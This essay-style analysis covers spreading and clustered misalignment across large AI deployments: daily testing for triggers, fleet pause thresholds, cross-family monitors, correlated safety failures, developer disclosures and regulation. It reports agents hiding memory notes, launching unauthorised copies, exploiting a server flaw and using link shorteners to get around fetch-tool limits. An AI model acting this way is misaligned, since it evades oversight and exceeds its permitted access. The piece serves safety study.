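An audit before release tests a model only under that week's conditions. Running a smaller version every day, with the current system prompt, tools, date and news, would catch some triggers as they appear. A thousand runs a day would detect a trigger that misaligns one episode in ten almost immediately, and would have about a 63 per cent chance each day of detecting one that misaligns one in 1,000. These runs would use very little compute compared with 10 million episodes of real use.

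Redwood Research points out that people's time is harder to find, because the auditors may already be working on the next model. Some conditions are also hard to reproduce. After six months, a memory bank has gone through a long chain of edits that kept some notes and removed others, and a tester can imitate its size but not its history. Mallen suggests looking at the real memory instead, for instance at how often agents refer to each note. An agent could read the notes, though it may not report one that it has come to agree with.

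Daily tests would also show whether the model's behaviour is drifting, which is relevant to Anthropic's argument that its models aren't capable enough to spread a misaligned goal unnoticed. Redwood Research largely accepts this argument for Mythos Preview but expects it to stop holding soon.

### Stopping many agents at once

Pausing the fleet limits how long a trigger can cause failures, and a cluster of failures is easy to recognise if the monitor rarely raises false alarms. Suppose the monitor catches one misaligned episode in ten and never raises a false alarm. If there are ten scattered failures a day, it flags one on average. A rule that pauses the fleet at the eighth flag in a day would then do so by mistake about once in 270 years. On a trigger day, it would pause the fleet after about 12 minutes.

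False alarms can make a pause come too late. If the monitor also wrongly flags one ordinary episode in 1,000, it produces 10,000 flags on a normal day. A trigger day adds 1,000 more, but it would take about six hours for the excess to reach five standard deviations above the normal count. A harm that needs 1,000 simultaneous failures would have occurred after 2.4 hours. The value of a pause button therefore depends mostly on the monitor's false-alarm rate, so it is odd to discuss the two separately.

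A full pause interrupts every customer and may leave an agent halfway through moving a database. The developer could pause only the episodes that share a certain tool or file, but would first have to know which one is the trigger. Aviation has a precedent for a full pause. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash in March 2019, because every aircraft of the type had the same flight-control software. They had not grounded it after the first crash, five months earlier.

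A pause stops only the agents the developer knows about, so a copy that a model had launched without permission would keep running. According to Redwood Research, current models are starting to show signs of being able to launch such copies inside a company. A copy might also alter other agents' prompts or memory files, or the servers those agents run on.

### Monitors from another model family

Adding a monitor built on a different model helps more when its misses overlap less with those of the existing monitor. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of misaligned acts independently, 1 per cent of acts get past both. If half of each monitor's misses are acts that both always miss, and the rest are independent, just over 5 per cent get past both. Using another company's model means sending that company transcripts that may contain customers' secrets or unpublished research. A developer could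 avoid this by using a different model of its own, but that model may be weaker.

The benefit may also shrink if the overlap in errors that Kim and colleagues measured keeps growing as models become more accurate. Products with different names can run on the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, so a Fable monitor watching a Mythos agent would add very little variety.

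In February, Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, with another Claude model that read at least 10 per cent of most users' prompts. Anthropic's researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing, and found few important cases that Claude models acting as monitors or graders had missed. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed effectively no favouritism when grading work they knew was their own, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a little. These checks are reassuring about collusion, but they don't address whether text that triggers misbehaviour in one model could also confuse an honest monitor.

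The 10 per cent sample would still include about 1,000 of 10,000 failures from a shared trigger, so its small size is less of a problem in that case. The gap was much larger for outside customers, for whom Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage in February beyond voluntary reports from users or researchers.

Mallen's cheaper alternative is to use a copy of the same model, without the agent's long-term memory, as the monitor. This copy would resist contagion through that memory, but it would still read the transcript, including any trigger in it, and it might not recognise a bad action without the agent's full context. It could also cost more to run than a monitor that shares the agent's context, which could reuse the agent's computation.

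### Do safety techniques fail together?

Developers generally hope that several imperfect safeguards will together give good protection. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten techniques, each failing one time in ten, would all fail at once one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated. To see which case is closer to the truth, they checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in capability or a model that pretends to be aligned early in training.

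The inexpensive techniques overlapped most. Training on human ratings, training on an AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one share five of the seven weaknesses. The two researchers see more promise in combining debate, where AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly. Together these cover almost all of the weaknesses, but with either one, a model may still behave well in the situations it was trained on and differently elsewhere. Six of the seven techniques share this weakness, which is the one that matters most for in-context misalignment.

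Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is a table of judgements without any measured correlations. It also leaves out monitoring and testing, which they think could add useful variety because these methods work differently. That variety may not be enough, because staged release, daily testing and pausing all depend on recognising misbehaviour when it happens. If all three rely on the same monitor and it misses some kind of misbehaviour, the release widens, the tests pass and nobody pauses the deployment. In the beta-factor model, $b$ would be close to one for that kind of misbehaviour.

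### What developers report

In his 2026 survey for Redwood Research, Mallen found that only Anthropic had discussed misalignment spreading during the deployment of a particular model. The first four rows below come from that survey, and most of the models they cover have since had successors.

| Document | Treatment of spread or clustering |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 system card | No substantive analysis of loss of control |
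| xAI, Grok 4.1 model card | No substantive analysis of loss of control |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 system card | Evidence on monitoring, but nothing on spread |
| Meta, Muse Spark report | An overall judgement on loss of control, but nothing on spread |
| Anthropic, February 2026 risk report | A section on limits to the spread of plans and of context-dependent misalignment |
| Anthropic, April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview | A section with the same title |
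| Anthropic, August 2026 risk report | Separate claims about context-dependent misalignment, but no section or pathway named for spread |

Mallen thought the April analysis was largely good but ad hoc, because Anthropic's overall risk assessment never referred to it. He proposed that Anthropic add spread between copies as a separate risk pathway and discuss whether a model's motivations stay stable over a deployment. In August Anthropic kept eight pathways and did not add that one, but it listed as a limitation that propensities might change suddenly with scale.

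Clustering gets less attention than spread. In February, Anthropic estimated how many misaligned acts each pathway would need, a first step towards identifying harms with a threshold. But it treated the lack of coherent goals as evidence against pathways that need many acts, the inference Anderson rejects.

Later system cards rely on the August report. Anthropic's overall assessment in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains" low, as set out in August. The rating for Mythos 5.2 was also low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agreed with that rating but complained that such ratings ultimately come down to "vibes". A developer can carry a rating over to a new model, but the new model's prompts, tools and users will differ from those on which the original judgement was based.

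Anthropic has started to publish more often between these documents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) covers cases with minimal real-world impact and sorts them by what Claude did. In one category, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in another it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own fetch tool. Every agent with that tool has the same limits, so failures could plausibly cluster there. To find out whether they do, Anthropic would have to sort the cases by what the episodes had in common and report how many episodes involved the same limit without trouble.

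### What laws and frameworks require

No law or company framework seems to limit the number of events in a deployment or the size of its worst day. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closest among the frameworks, because its risk reports cover the company's activities as a whole, including models used only internally. The reports give their conclusions in words, such as "very low but not negligible", rather than as numbers.

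California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk partly by harm to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Ten thousand small failures spread over three years would presumably not qualify, however much damage they did in total, but the same failures on one day might if a court treated them as one incident. The Act also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which would be a natural place to report deployment-level figures. The European Union's AI Act takes account of scale by presuming that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption helps decide which models face stricter duties but doesn't limit how often they may fail.

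According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed late in 2026 that companies be required to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a frontier model or use it internally. Under his plan, independent evaluators would have access to the companies' operations, and regulators could block a deployment whose risks they judged unacceptable. Regulators would still have to decide how many misalignment events a year are acceptable, and whether a hundred on one day count the same as a hundred spread over the year.
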